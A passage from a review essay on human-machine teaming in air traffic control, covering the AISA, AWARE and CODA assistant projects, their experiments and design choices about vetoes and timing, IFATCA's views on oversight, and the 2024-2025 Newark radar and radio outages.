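Each controller did a training run and a run with light traffic, then four more runs in random order. These four lasted between 5 and 23 minutes and had 19 to 32 aircraft. Two people played the pilots and sometimes disobeyed on purpose. In one run, three aircraft were on conflicting paths and another flew past its assigned altitude. In another run, a pilot ignored a speed instruction, and in a third, two reserved military areas opened and closed. In the shortest run, pilots did not descend when first told to.

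The project measured controllers' awareness with questions during the work, questions while the simulation was frozen, and self-ratings, and it also tracked their eye movements. *Deliverable 5.2*, the project's report on the experiments (Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), reports that controllers who stayed aware fixated less on aircraft or conflicts and were better at filtering out non-critical information.

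Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) compared people with software in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*. They drew 20 of the 80 main exercises at random, ran the software on the recorded traffic and counted the lapses made by the people and by the software.

| What needed attention | Occasions | Controllers' lapses | Software's lapses |
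|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with instructions | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Transfer to the next sector | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Taking over new aircraft | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Reserved airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicts between aircraft | 78 | 16 | 10 |

Apart from conflicts, the software had no lapses, and it did particularly well on unexpected deviations. This makes sense because a controller who has heard a pilot confirm an instruction to slow down has little reason to check again, while the software compares the instructed and actual speeds every time it processes the traffic.

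However, the comparison favors the software, because controllers had to correct a deviation within 30 seconds, while the software only had to produce a message. A controller who noticed a harmless deviation but dealt with something more urgent first therefore counted as having lost awareness. In the third row, controllers had to mark on the screen that they had taken over an aircraft. The software only had to register that the pilot had called, because it wasn't connected to the labels on the screen.

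The table also omits unnecessary messages, so a program that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Samardžić and colleagues excluded some of the automated tasks from the comparison partly because too many outputs complicated the analysis. A controller would have the same difficulty and less time to sort through the outputs.

### Conflicts missed and conflicts invented

The software missed 10 of the 78 conflicts. The controllers let 16 develop until they set off the short-term conflict alert, a standard alarm that gives about two minutes' warning. Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that the controllers and the software agreed only partly about conflicts, and that each also reported some that did not exist.

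A second observer that makes mistakes can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the first's. If the software's misses were independent of the controllers' misses, we would expect about two of the 78 conflicts to be missed by both (16 × 10 / 78). If both tended to miss the same difficult cases, the number could be as high as ten. Samardžić and colleagues concluded that the software could make up for every human lapse. That would be true only if it had detected all 16 conflicts that the controllers missed, and the researchers don't report whether it did.

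The conflict module's predictions were about 70 per cent accurate, and some were inconsistent with one another. An accuracy figure does not distinguish between missed conflicts and false alarms, which affect controllers differently. Suppose there are ten real conflicts in a shift, and the software detects nine of them but also gives twenty false alarms. More than two thirds of its warnings are then wrong, and a controller who learns this will probably start to ignore them.

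The project's public statements were more favourable than its data. Radišić told CORDIS that the system's awareness had not lapsed, which the ten missed conflicts contradict. In an interview with the SESAR Joint Undertaking, he said that the learned models had predicted all serious conflicts, provided they had enough training data. However, ZHAW's *Improving airspace surveillance with human-machine teams* describes the modules as still needing more data.

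### Spoken messages on top of the radio

In the second experiment, another group of licensed controllers received the machine's input as pre-recorded spoken messages, which the researchers played at moments they judged relevant. Controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster with the messages than without them. This is AISA's most encouraging result, and it is evidence that well-timed hints help. But because the researchers chose the moments, the experiment did not test whether the software could do so.

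The messages also distracted the controllers and added to their workload. Controllers already have to listen to the radio, understand each pilot, reply and check that the pilot repeats the instruction correctly. They expect only pilots to talk to them, so another voice competes with the calls they most need to hear. They also have to act on speech when it arrives or remember it, whereas a mark on the screen, like a speed bug in the cockpit, stays there until they have a free moment.

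Kearney's spoken radar alerts do not contradict this, because they were single words heard by people with no other task.

Some controllers also found that the messages came too early. Software can look far ahead, which helps with planning efficient routes, but controllers must handle the most urgent problem first. If two aircraft will come too close in three minutes, a correct warning about another pair in twelve minutes is an interruption. Samardžić and colleagues had cautioned that notifying controllers immediately could waste their attention.

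In terms of distributed awareness, AISA added a node with good information to the network without designing an adequate transaction between it and the controller. The project had defined 57 monitoring tasks in detail, but its interface was rudimentary. The result fits the hypothesis by Stanton and colleagues that extra communication can harm awareness. Häusler Hermann and colleagues similarly concluded that accuracy is not enough and that fitting the machine's awareness into the controller's work will take considerable effort.

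The project's CORDIS summary suggests giving active warnings only for important, time-critical matters and presenting everything else more passively. For example, both aircraft might flash when a conflict is imminent, while a small symbol might appear beside the label when the controller could offer a shorter route. AISA did not compare spoken messages with visual ones, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

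### Why controllers marked themselves down

The researchers also asked controllers about the traffic and shortly afterwards gave them the machine's answers to the same questions. Controllers who received these answers tended to rate their own awareness somewhat lower.

One likely reason is that the machine's answers showed them some of what they had missed, which self-ratings such as SART normally leave out. Another possible reason is that people and machines build a picture differently. Ruth Häusler, who led ZHAW's part of the work, called humans "minimalists" in perception because they form a picture from a few inputs, while a machine goes through all the data. A sparse picture can seem inadequate next to an exhaustive answer, even if it contains everything the controller needs.

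ZHAW took the lower ratings to mean that the set-up had improved controllers' monitoring, but the ratings alone don't show this. The controllers may have become more realistic about their awareness, or they may simply have lost confidence, sometimes because of a wrong answer from the machine. Comparing each controller's ratings with the number of questions they answered correctly, before and after the feedback, would help distinguish these explanations.

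Häusler Hermann and colleagues acknowledged limits in both experiments. The unfamiliar simulator made the measures of human awareness less valid, and the second experiment used an early version of the software with an inadequate interface. A better interface would probably remove some of the extra workload. But the simulator lacked some of the alarms that Skyguide's controllers rely on, so in a real control room there might be fewer human lapses for the software to catch.

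Half of the participants said they were willing to trust future AI tools, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative. These responses are fairly favourable, given that the participants had just used a prototype that hindered their work.

### AWARE: modelling the controller

AISA's software had detailed information about the aircraft but almost none about the controller. It could not distinguish a controller who had overlooked a conflict from one who had seen it and was waiting for the right moment to act. The successor project, AWARE, began in June 2024 and was due to end in November 2026. It is meant to correct an imbalance described in CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, in which controllers understand how their machines work but the machines have no model of what the controllers are doing.

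AWARE estimates a controller's intent from eye tracking and a record of how she uses the workstation. Suppose two aircraft will be in conflict in eight minutes. If the controller has looked back and forth between them and opened the altitude menu for one, she is probably already solving the problem, and the assistant can leave her alone. If she has looked at neither for several minutes, the assistant can highlight them. The software is also meant to detect when a controller has lost awareness and help her regain it. Controllers could choose which actions the assistant carries out.

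Gaze is weak evidence of understanding, though. A controller can look at two labels without realising that the flights will meet, which Endsley would call perception without comprehension. In AISA's own eye-tracking data, controllers with better awareness fixed their gaze less on aircraft and conflicts. Software that treated a long look as a sign of awareness could therefore rate the less aware controllers higher.

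Controllers also differ in style. ZHAW's researchers saw some collect and weigh several pieces of information before giving pilots their instructions together, while others gave instructions promptly and changed their approach more often. Both styles kept the traffic safe. A model trained mostly on controllers who act promptly could wrongly classify those who wait as having missed something.

If the assistant wrongly infers that a controller has overlooked a conflict, she gets an unnecessary reminder. The opposite error is more dangerous, because she gets no warning of a conflict she has missed. It would be safer to let the estimate of her intent change the timing and form of minor advice, but never suppress a warning of an imminent conflict.

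DIALOG, a parallel European project that began in September 2024, infers intent from speech. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, it applies speech recognition to exchanges between pilots and controllers, and uses voice, physiological signals and behaviour to assess workload and attention. Its assistant is meant to use these assessments to divide tasks between person and software. An instruction to climb is much clearer evidence of intent than a glance, but it comes only after the controller has decided. Gaze may therefore be more useful for preventing an oversight, and speech for checking that an instruction fits the rest of the traffic.

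In 2026 the AWARE team presented its attention-tracking tools and its simulations with human participants at an open day in Iceland, which more than fifty people attended on site and online. The University of Zagreb's announcement reports no numerical results. To find out whether modelling intent solves AISA's problem, researchers would have to give controllers the same warnings either as soon as the software generates them or when the model calculates that they are needed, then compare distraction and the number of missed conflicts under each method.

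### Thirty seconds to refuse

AWARE has replaced the part of AISA that performed worst. In *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe a new conflict tool that does not use machine learning, although the rest of the assistant does. It calculates how close each pair of aircraft will come, based on their predicted paths for the next 15 minutes. Besides conflicts, it flags "situations of interest", in which two aircraft will pass less than ten miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, because controllers usually want to watch these too.

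Engineers can retrace such a calculation step by step, which they can't easily do with a neural network. But the result is only as good as the predicted paths. The paper describes the tool and applies it to a traffic scenario. It leaves requirements for false and missed alerts to later work, so we can't yet compare the tool with AISA's 70 per cent.

The tool also proposes a manoeuvre for each conflict. It tests the manoeuvre with delays of 0, 15 and 30 seconds, and treats it as conflict-free only if all three versions are clear. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the tool calculates again. This is sensible because aircraft keep moving, and a correct recommendation can become wrong while someone is reading it. The tool also considers what each aircraft will be doing when the two meet, so that it does not propose a climb for a descending aircraft.

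Pérez-Castán and colleagues foresee two ways of using the proposals. In *advisory mode*, the controller decides and remains responsible for every task. Their account of *execution mode* is less clear. In one passage, the software carries out the manoeuvre by itself after informing the controller for a set time, initially 30 seconds. In another, the software acts only if the controller accepts the proposal.

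These correspond to the veto and consent conditions in Rebensky's drone experiment, where people corrected the fewest wrong labels under veto. The difference matters most when the controller is busy, because if silence counts as agreement, she approves any proposal she has no time to read. The paper leaves formal responsibility with her on the grounds that she is fully aware of what the software is about to do, but half a minute of notice does not guarantee that she is.

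## Assistants that take over minor tasks from controllers

Unlike AWARE's conflict tool, which deals with the most dangerous part of an en-route controller's job, the parallel European project CODA ("controller adaptive digital assistant") began with the least dangerous part. Its software takes over small routine tasks when a controller gets busy and returns them when traffic eases. The controller still makes every decision about separating aircraft. SESAR funded the project from September 2023 to February 2026, and its partners included the French civil aviation school ENAC and the controllers' federation IFATCA.

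CODA is an example of adaptive automation, in which the software changes the division of work according to traffic, workload or the operator's state. When the operator makes the change, researchers call the automation *adaptable*. CODA combines the two, because the software proposes or starts a change and the controller can refuse or reverse it. This is meant to help controllers through busy periods without leaving them out of the loop.

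### What the assistant may take over

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is allowed to help with changing an aircraft's transponder code (the number that identifies it on radar), assigning a standard arrival route, passing on routine information such as air pressure, or preparing to hand an aircraft to the next sector. It is not allowed to detect or resolve conflicts, or to take over any task for a flight in a known or suspected conflict.

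Whether a task counts as minor depends on its purpose. The assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic or a shortcut to save fuel, but the controller handles either one when it is needed to keep aircraft apart.

This rule is sensible, but the software can't always apply it, because sometimes only the controller knows the purpose. She may be delaying an instruction so she can keep her options open. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that CODA does not fully represent such plans, and leave it to the controller to refuse the help or take the task back.

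The assistant also takes over tasks only in a limited sense. A task moves to the assistant's side of a screen, where the assistant tracks or prepares it, but the assistant has no general authority to give pilots instructions. For routine information, it may only remind the controller, who then has less to remember but still has to do all the talking.

### From traffic and brain signals to a mode

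The software rates three things: the traffic, the load of routine tasks, and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. Each gets a 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future. For mental state, a higher number means a greater need for support. The software then combines each pair:

score = (weight of present × present rating) + (weight of future × predicted rating)

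The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is light now but will soon be heavy scores (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. The highest of the three scores determines the mode:

- **Manual:** the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller does everything.
- **Proactive-Light:** the assistant recommends taking a task and waits for her to confirm.
- **Proactive-Strong:** the assistant takes a task and notifies her, and she can veto this.

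The last two modes resemble the consent and veto conditions in Rebensky's drone experiment. The mode goes up only after the score has stayed above a threshold for a minimum time, and comes down only when the score falls below a lower threshold, which stops the system from switching back and forth. Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, so the assistant can no longer act on its own initiative if a sensor slips.

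Because the formula uses the highest score, a tired controller's mental state alone could trigger Proactive-Strong even when traffic and task load are both low. The software would then take work away from someone who already has too little to do. Veyrié and colleagues write that the controller's state should support more automation when traffic or task load is also high, but their formula doesn't include this condition. Designers could easily add it.

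Six ratings with three values each give 729 combinations, far more than a controller could learn. The project therefore also developed a decision tree that reaches a recommendation in at most four steps. Each path through the tree is a short rule, such as "increase automation because traffic will soon be heavy", which the software can show as its explanation. To check whether the rules seemed reasonable, the project collected 215 judgements from its own partners, students and expert controllers about what the system should do in particular situations.

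### One busy period, task by task

Veyrié and colleagues don't fix the thresholds, so this invented example assumes equal weights and thresholds of 2 for Proactive-Light and 2.75 for Proactive-Strong. The traffic score is the highest of the three throughout.

| Time | Mode | Code change for flight A | Arrival route for flight B | Handover of flight C | Conflict between D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
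| 10:00 | Manual | Controller | Controller | Controller | None |
| 10:05 | Proactive-Light | Controller (assistant offers) | Controller (assistant offers) | Controller | None |
| 10:06 | Proactive-Light | Assistant | Controller | Controller | None |
| 10:10 | Proactive-Strong | Finished | Controller | Assistant | Controller |
| 10:11 | Proactive-Strong | Finished | Controller | Controller | Controller |

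At 10:00 traffic is light and is forecast to stay light, so the score is 1. By 10:05 the software predicts heavy traffic, and the score rises to 2. The assistant offers to handle the code change and the arrival route. The controller lets it handle the code change but keeps the arrival route, because she has not yet decided the order of arrivals.

By 10:10 traffic is heavy and will stay heavy, which gives a score of 3. The assistant announces that it is taking the handover of flight C, and the controller lets it. A minute later the next sector's controller questions the aircraft's altitude. The first controller takes the handover back, which she can do because the assistant has not yet carried it out. Meanwhile flights D and E have started to converge, so she keeps every task for them. When traffic eases, the system returns to Manual through Proactive-Light.

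Responsibility for the handover changed twice in about a minute, at the busiest point of the period. At 10:05, an offer would have lapsed if the controller ignored it, but at 10:10 her silence counted as agreement. A controller who loses track of the mode could therefore give away a task she meant to keep.

### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants were eight experienced en-route controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. In the first workshop, before anyone discussed automation, the researchers asked controllers where they would and would not welcome help. Participants in the later workshops reviewed sketches and a working prototype.

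The controllers liked the idea of delegating routine tasks, but they wanted the limits on delegation to depend on the situation. For example, managing aircraft in a holding pattern may be a minor task with a few aircraft but a critical one with many. They also wanted to see what the assistant was about to do, and asked for a symbol on the radar screen beside any value it had changed.

The controllers' strongest objections concerned timing. The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a takeover, which they called "much too short". They wanted ten seconds or, preferably, fifteen, and the option to reclaim a task at any time before the assistant started on it. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because these affect how they plan the traffic. One comment was that three minutes' notice "becomes uncomfortable".

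The controllers did not ask for longer explanations. The final design shows what changed, which flight it affects, why now, what happens next and what the controller can do about it, with more detail available on request. The controllers also wanted information about their own mental state to be brief. The one-word warning "FATIGUE" was enough, and some suggested alerting a supervisor too.

These requests are consistent with AISA, where spoken messages distracted controllers even when the content was useful. However, all eight experts taught at ENAC, which helped develop CODA, and only two attended the last workshop, where the timing figures came up. Fifteen seconds is a sensible value to test first, but nobody has yet shown that it is long enough.

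### Four controllers in Madrid

The workshops collected opinions and did not measure performance. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the project's test, in which four controllers from IFATCA handled simulated traffic in Madrid in March 2025 while speaking to people who played the pilots. Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, fell in another and peaked twice in a third.

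The prototype they used differed from the system that Veyrié and colleagues describe. For technical reasons, it allocated whole flights instead of individual tasks. It marked the AI's flights with a yellow circle and had two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the controller approved each allocation. At the higher level, the software assigned selected flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back.

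| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts at peak traffic | Fewer |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |
| Number of flights handled | No measurable effect |

Workload did not change significantly, although reducing it at busy times was a main reason for building CODA. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time it took to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Learning effects should fade with practice, but controllers will still have to monitor those aircraft as long as they are responsible for them.

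CODA (2025) nevertheless announced "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". The announcement also covered an earlier workshop and a smaller simulation, so it does not strictly contradict the Madrid result. But it would give most readers too favourable an impression.

Bonelli's presentation gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and four controllers are too few to support firm conclusions. The drop in conflicts is encouraging, but the system took over entire flights, so we can't infer from it what an assistant limited to code changes and reminders would achieve. The test also didn't show whether adapting to the controller helped or whether any assistance would have done as well. Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA with a version that stays in a fixed mode, which would answer this.

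According to Bonelli, sensors that record the brain's electrical activity reliably assessed all the mental states studied in real time. Predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. These weaker predictions are a problem for a system that is supposed to step in before a controller gets into difficulty.

### The work of keeping track of the assistant

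A critic could say that CODA replaces one burden with another, because the controller no longer has to remember a code change but must know who is handling it, which mode the system is in and whether a task is about to be reassigned. Fixed roles made this meta-awareness easy to maintain on the electricity grid, but CODA can change roles several times an hour.

Monitoring a controller's body gives her another thing to think about, and if she sees her stress reading rise, she may start attending to her stress instead of the traffic. The reading may also be wrong, since many things besides mental state affect signals such as heart rate, and studies disagree about how some mental states affect them.

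Veyrié and colleagues anticipated most of this. They argue that controllers should be able to rely on the display instead of their memory. Each flight has a card in either the controller's column or the assistant's, so a glance shows who is responsible, much as a speed bug shows a pilot the right speed. The mode is always visible and never changes silently. The system has only three modes, and delays and separate thresholds keep it from switching between them too often. The main view leaves out details about mental state to discourage controllers from monitoring themselves.

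This design works well against forgetting who owns a task. It does less to help controllers check whether the assistant is doing the task properly, which is what kept the controllers in Madrid busy. One workshop participant said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." But a controller who stops checking depends entirely on the assistant being right, and one who checks everything saves little effort. The design can only be worthwhile for tasks that take much less work to check than to do.

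The prototype showed the assistant's information on a separate screen, which made its source obvious but gave the controller another place to look. Veyrié and colleagues would prefer to put the most important cues on or near the radar picture and keep the details elsewhere. If the cues look too much like the radar data, however, the controller may not notice that a value came from the assistant.

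### Questions for a supervisor with nothing to do

Unlike CODA, which takes work away from overloaded people, a tool from Delft University of Technology gives small tasks to people who only watch automation. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, had four staff members and four students supervise a simulated sector in which scripted software did all the controlling. None were professional controllers, but all had taken part in similar studies.

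Every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared in a box beside the radar screen and stayed open for 30 seconds. In some runs the questions were about perception and understanding, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. In others they were about understanding and projection, such as whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a further conflict. After 7 or 29 minutes of supervision the automation failed, an alarm sounded, and the participants had to control the traffic themselves.

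The questions about projection took longer to answer (p = .027), but they seemed to prepare people better. At the first rating after the failure, workload differed significantly between the two kinds of question (p = .035). Workload rose least when people had supervised for 29 minutes and answered the projection questions. This fits Endsley's model, since someone who has just worked out where the traffic is heading has less to reconstruct when the automation stops.

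Feeling less overloaded did not make the participants control traffic better. The kind of question had no significant effect on how close aircraft came to each other, how long the conflict alarm was on, or how many heading and speed instructions participants gave. No two aircraft came closer than the five-mile minimum in any run. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because all the aircraft flew at the same altitude and the participants did not have to speak to pilots.

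Every run in the experiment included questions, so the results can show that one kind of prompt is better than another but not that prompting is better than leaving people alone. The alarm told participants that the automation had failed, so the experiment did not test whether prompts help people notice a failure.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for a working control room and might be more useful in training. It neither explained the automation nor let people practise controlling aircraft. Participants who had experienced an early failure found the tool's questions more useful but also more annoying, probably because they distrusted the automation and wanted to watch the traffic, and the questions distracted them.

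### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, another SESAR project, tried to make advice on conflicts easier to accept. It studied advice that matched an individual controller's way of solving them, and displays that showed more of the reasons for a recommendation. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* lists a first simulation and a later field simulation. The project collected data from people working in real time on SectorX, a research simulator developed in Delft.

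Personalised advice is appealing because a busy controller can quickly recognise her own kind of solution, but it also makes the software a weaker check on her decisions. If she habitually turns the faster of two aircraft, the software will recommend that too, even when it is a mistake.

Transparency might reduce this risk. If the display shows how close the aircraft will pass after the turn, the controller can judge the solution on its merits rather than its familiarity. To test this, researchers need to include some bad recommendations in their trials. Otherwise the advice that controllers accept most often will look best, whether or not it makes traffic safer.

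### Cooperation, collaboration and a shared picture

Systems like CODA also raise the question for regulators of how much information a person and an AI need about each other's view of the traffic. EASA's 2024 concept paper on AI, which Veyrié and colleagues still used in 2026, distinguishes two forms of teamwork under human oversight. In *cooperation* (level 2A), the division of tasks follows a pattern set in advance. In *collaboration* (level 2B), the person and the AI can change their strategies and the division of tasks as they work, so they have to keep communicating and maintain a shared representation of the situation.

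If software always prepares transponder codes and does nothing else, the controller needs to learn this division of tasks only once. She must be able to see and correct the results, but the software needs no information about her plans. If the division can change at any moment, the controller and the software need the same information about who is doing what. Their assessments of the traffic must also be compatible, or the software will take over tasks at the wrong time.

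Collaboration therefore draws on both sides of the dispute over shared and compatible awareness. CODA's display gives the controller much of the information she needs to collaborate, but the software has less of the information it needs about her. It may estimate her fatigue and still fail to detect that she is deliberately holding back an instruction. AWARE's model of intent is meant to fill this gap.

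Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration of the level 2B idea and do not claim that it is a mature system. EASA's concept paper is guidance, though the agency is preparing formal rules. According to IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026), presented in April 2026, a rulemaking group had been working towards a notice of proposed amendment, the agency's formal proposal for changing its rules.

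### The controllers' federation on joint systems

IFATCA objects to classifying systems by level of automation. Its guidance for designers and users, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), argues that such scales treat people and machines as separate and make full automation look like the natural goal. It recommends judging the performance of the whole system, including controllers, technology and organisation. This approach is close to Hutchins's view of the cockpit, and the guidance draws on related work by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods.

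The guidance is particularly critical of the *left-over strategy*, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The rest tends to be rare and difficult situations, which people then face with little recent practice. IFATCA wants technology to strengthen what controllers can do while they stay actively in control.

CODA, in which IFATCA was a partner, only partly meets this standard. The controller still maintains the traffic picture and handles all the conflicts, so she continues to practise her most important skills. But CODA also gives routine tasks to software and leaves the hard ones to her, which is uncomfortably close to the strategy that IFATCA criticises. Routine tasks may have benefits that a task list doesn't show. When a controller gives a pilot a new code, she also looks at the aircraft and hears whether the pilot responds promptly. Telephone calls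 about switching similarly kept the operator of an electricity grid informed. The controllers in Toulouse advised using the assistant in moderation to preserve their skills.

In its 2026 report, IFATCA accepts extra workload from a new tool only if safety and resilience clearly improve. In Madrid, workload stayed about the same and conflicts fell at peak times, so CODA would meet this standard if a larger trial confirmed both results. IFATCA also calls for designers to plan for the tool's failure, with clear fallback procedures and training for working without it. The Madrid scenarios varied the amount of traffic, and Bonelli reports no test in which the assistant failed.

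IFATCA argues that controllers can't reasonably bear full responsibility for the errors of opaque software they had no part in designing. The federation is defending its members, but researchers without that interest have raised a similar concern. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. CODA's original five-second veto is an example, because the time could run out while the controller was talking to a pilot.

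## Newark's airspace run from Philadelphia: when the links fail

Controllers in Philadelphia guide aircraft in and out of Newark Liberty International Airport, one of the busiest in the United States, from about 85 miles away. On 28 April 2025, and again on 9 May, they lost their radar screens and radios for about 90 seconds because the communications lines feeding this equipment failed. A controller whose CODA assistant stops working still has radar and radio. AI did not cause the Newark failures or mediate between the controllers and the traffic. The case matters here because every remote operation needs to receive data and send instructions, whatever software it uses.

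### The controllers moved and the radar system stayed

Approach controllers handle aircraft between the en-route sectors and the airport tower. Like en-route controllers, they work from radar and radio. Until July 2024, Newark's approach controllers sat in Westbury on Long Island, in the same facility as the controllers for Kennedy and LaGuardia. They were therefore already working remotely before the move to Philadelphia, which changed the route the data took.

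The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, moved the work because Westbury was short of staff. In 2020 the facility had 125 fully certified controllers against a target of 226, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FAA Moved Newark Air Traffic Control Without Comprehensive Plan* (2026), and Philadelphia was more successful at training new ones. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* that only seven controllers volunteered to move, although incentives reached $100,000 for some. The FAA sent compulsory notices to 17 others, and 12 controllers eventually moved.

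When the controllers moved from Long Island to Philadelphia, STARS, the system that turns radar signals into the picture on their screens, stayed in New York. According to FAA (2025) statements, telecommunications lines carried its output to Philadelphia. The controllers' picture of Newark's traffic therefore depended on a long connection that they had not needed before the move.

### From August 2024 to May 2025

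Flying's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage* describes the failures of 2024. The later entries below draw on FAA statements and WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* (2025).

| Date | What failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2024 | One controller's radar, for about 90 seconds, after a contractor's mistake | The controller guided half a dozen aircraft from memory |
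| September 2024 | Radar | Newark departures ran 105 minutes late on average |
| 6 November 2024 | All radio frequencies | The airspace closed for nearly an hour |
| 28 April 2025 | Radar and radio, for about 90 seconds | Several controllers went on leave |
| 9 May 2025 | Radar and radio, for about 90 seconds, at 3:55 in the morning | The FAA updated its software that evening |
| 11 May 2025 | The main line, but the backup held | The FAA stopped Newark traffic for about 45 minutes |
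| 19 May 2025 | Radio, for about two seconds | All aircraft stayed safely separated |

### A second line that did not take over

The April outage began with a burnt copper wire, according to Lynch in *DOT Watchdog To Probe Shift of Newark ATC Management*. Philadelphia had a backup line, but an FAA official told senators that it "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (Bloomberg Law, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). Lynch attributes the 9 May outage to a failure of both primary and redundant equipment.

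Two days later the main line failed again, and this time the backup worked. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy credited the software update. If he was right, the problem had probably been in switching to the backup line, not in the line itself.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two lines is down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently and the changeover always works, controllers have no line for about 53 minutes a year. That rises to about nine and a half hours if the changeover fails one time in ten. In that case, buying a third line would help much less than fixing the changeover.

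The FAA stopped traffic on 11 May even though the radar stayed on, because the earlier outages had left controllers worried. This was reasonable, since they had seen the backup fail twice and work once. They needed to know how far they could rely on their equipment, as well as what traffic it showed.

### What remained when the screens went black

*Newark radar failure left controllers blind for 90 seconds* (Versprille, 2025) cites a person familiar with the facility, who said that when radar or radio fails, there are no fail-safes and controllers have to wait. This describes the control room, but some knowledge of the traffic survived in the wider system, which also includes pilots, aircraft and other control facilities.

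When the radar screens went blank, the controllers had to rely partly on memory. In the cockpit Hutchins described, a pilot who forgets a speed can read it again from a card. A controller who loses radar has a remembered picture that goes out of date immediately, since an aircraft flying at 240 knots covers six nautical miles in 90 seconds. The controller has to project where each aircraft is now, which is Endsley's third level of awareness, without any new information from the first level, perception.

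Memory also helps only if the controller can pass it on. In August 2024 the controller could still direct the aircraft, but on 28 April the radio failed too, although it worked for at least one exchange without radar. When a United pilot asked to enter the airspace, a controller replied, "We don't have a radar so I don't know where you are", and told the pilot to "squawk VFR", meaning to set the transponder to the code for flights that navigate by sight. The pilot then at least knew not to count on the controller for separation from other traffic.

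Pilots know their own position, altitude and last instruction, and they have standard procedures for losing radio contact. They know much less about the aircraft around them. They may also take some time to realise that the link has failed, because a dead frequency sounds the same as a quiet one.

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if two get dangerously close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It doesn't use the lines to Philadelphia, so it should keep working during an outage. But it gives its instructions less than a minute before a possible collision and cannot organise a queue of arrivals. Neither the FAA's statements nor Flying's article mentions any aircraft needing it during these failures.

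The role of neighbouring facilities is better documented. During the radio failure of November 2024, a controller in the tower at nearby Teterboro said that about five sectors had called at once and that "they're turning every plane in the sky", and added, "I have no idea." Other controllers were evidently keeping aircraft away from Newark before everyone knew what had happened there. This fits Stanton and colleagues' tenet that one part of a system can make up for another's loss of awareness.

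When the radios came back, the controller handling approaches to Newark named three flights and asked whether anyone else could hear. The controller still had to find out who was on the frequency, which took another round of messages at a time when everybody wanted to speak.

Salmon had proposed that researchers test a network by removing parts of it, and the outages did this by accident. The recordings show neighbouring controllers diverting aircraft and a controller re-establishing contact. The claim that pilots and onboard equipment would also have prevented a collision is an inference from their capabilities. The safe outcome is weak evidence for this claim, because the failures of April and May 2025 were short and one happened before 4 a.m., when few aircraft fly.

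Overload and the out-of-the-loop problem don't explain these losses of awareness either. The controllers had been directing the traffic themselves until the screens went dark, and an attentive expert would have lost track of the aircraft just as quickly. An AI adviser in Philadelphia using the same feed would have lost the data too. It might have estimated the aircraft's positions for a minute or two, but it could not have detected a turn made after the feed failed.

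### Staffing turned seconds into weeks

The April outage badly shook controllers at the Philadelphia facility. Versprille's sources described tears and one case of heart palpitations. Several controllers took 45 days of trauma leave, which Flying magazine reports left 16 fully certified controllers available. In May, the FAA gave the number as 22 but did not say how many were on leave.

Sherrill (2025), then a member of Congress for New Jersey, wrote to the transportation secretary that only three controllers were on duty for several hours on the evening of 12 May, against a target of 14. Delays at Newark averaged more than an hour and a half that evening. WHYY attributed the delays to the shortage of controllers rather than a technical failure. Runway construction also reduced the number of flights the airport could handle that spring.

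The controller shortage existed long before the wire burnt, so better cables alone would not have ended the delays. But the two problems made each other worse. A 90-second fault took experienced controllers off the job for weeks, and the FAA could not quickly replace them because learning a particular piece of airspace can take years.

### Two facilities that used to share a room

Some problems arose without any equipment failure. In July 2024 a controller told NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports, that staff had received only a short spoken briefing before their first shift under the new arrangement. The briefing left out a change in how they had to enter handovers to the next controller. The controller warned that someone could now enter a handover too late, and called the absence of the Newark controllers from the room "a significant detriment to safety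 and efficiency".

In August another controller reported that Westbury and Philadelphia had both sent aircraft around a thunderstorm on the same heading and at the same altitude. The controller blamed a breakdown in communication between the facilities, but it is unclear from Flying's summary whether people or equipment had failed. Either way, each plan would have been sensible by itself, and the danger came from combining them. In terms of the distributed theory, the two sites no longer had compatible awareness.

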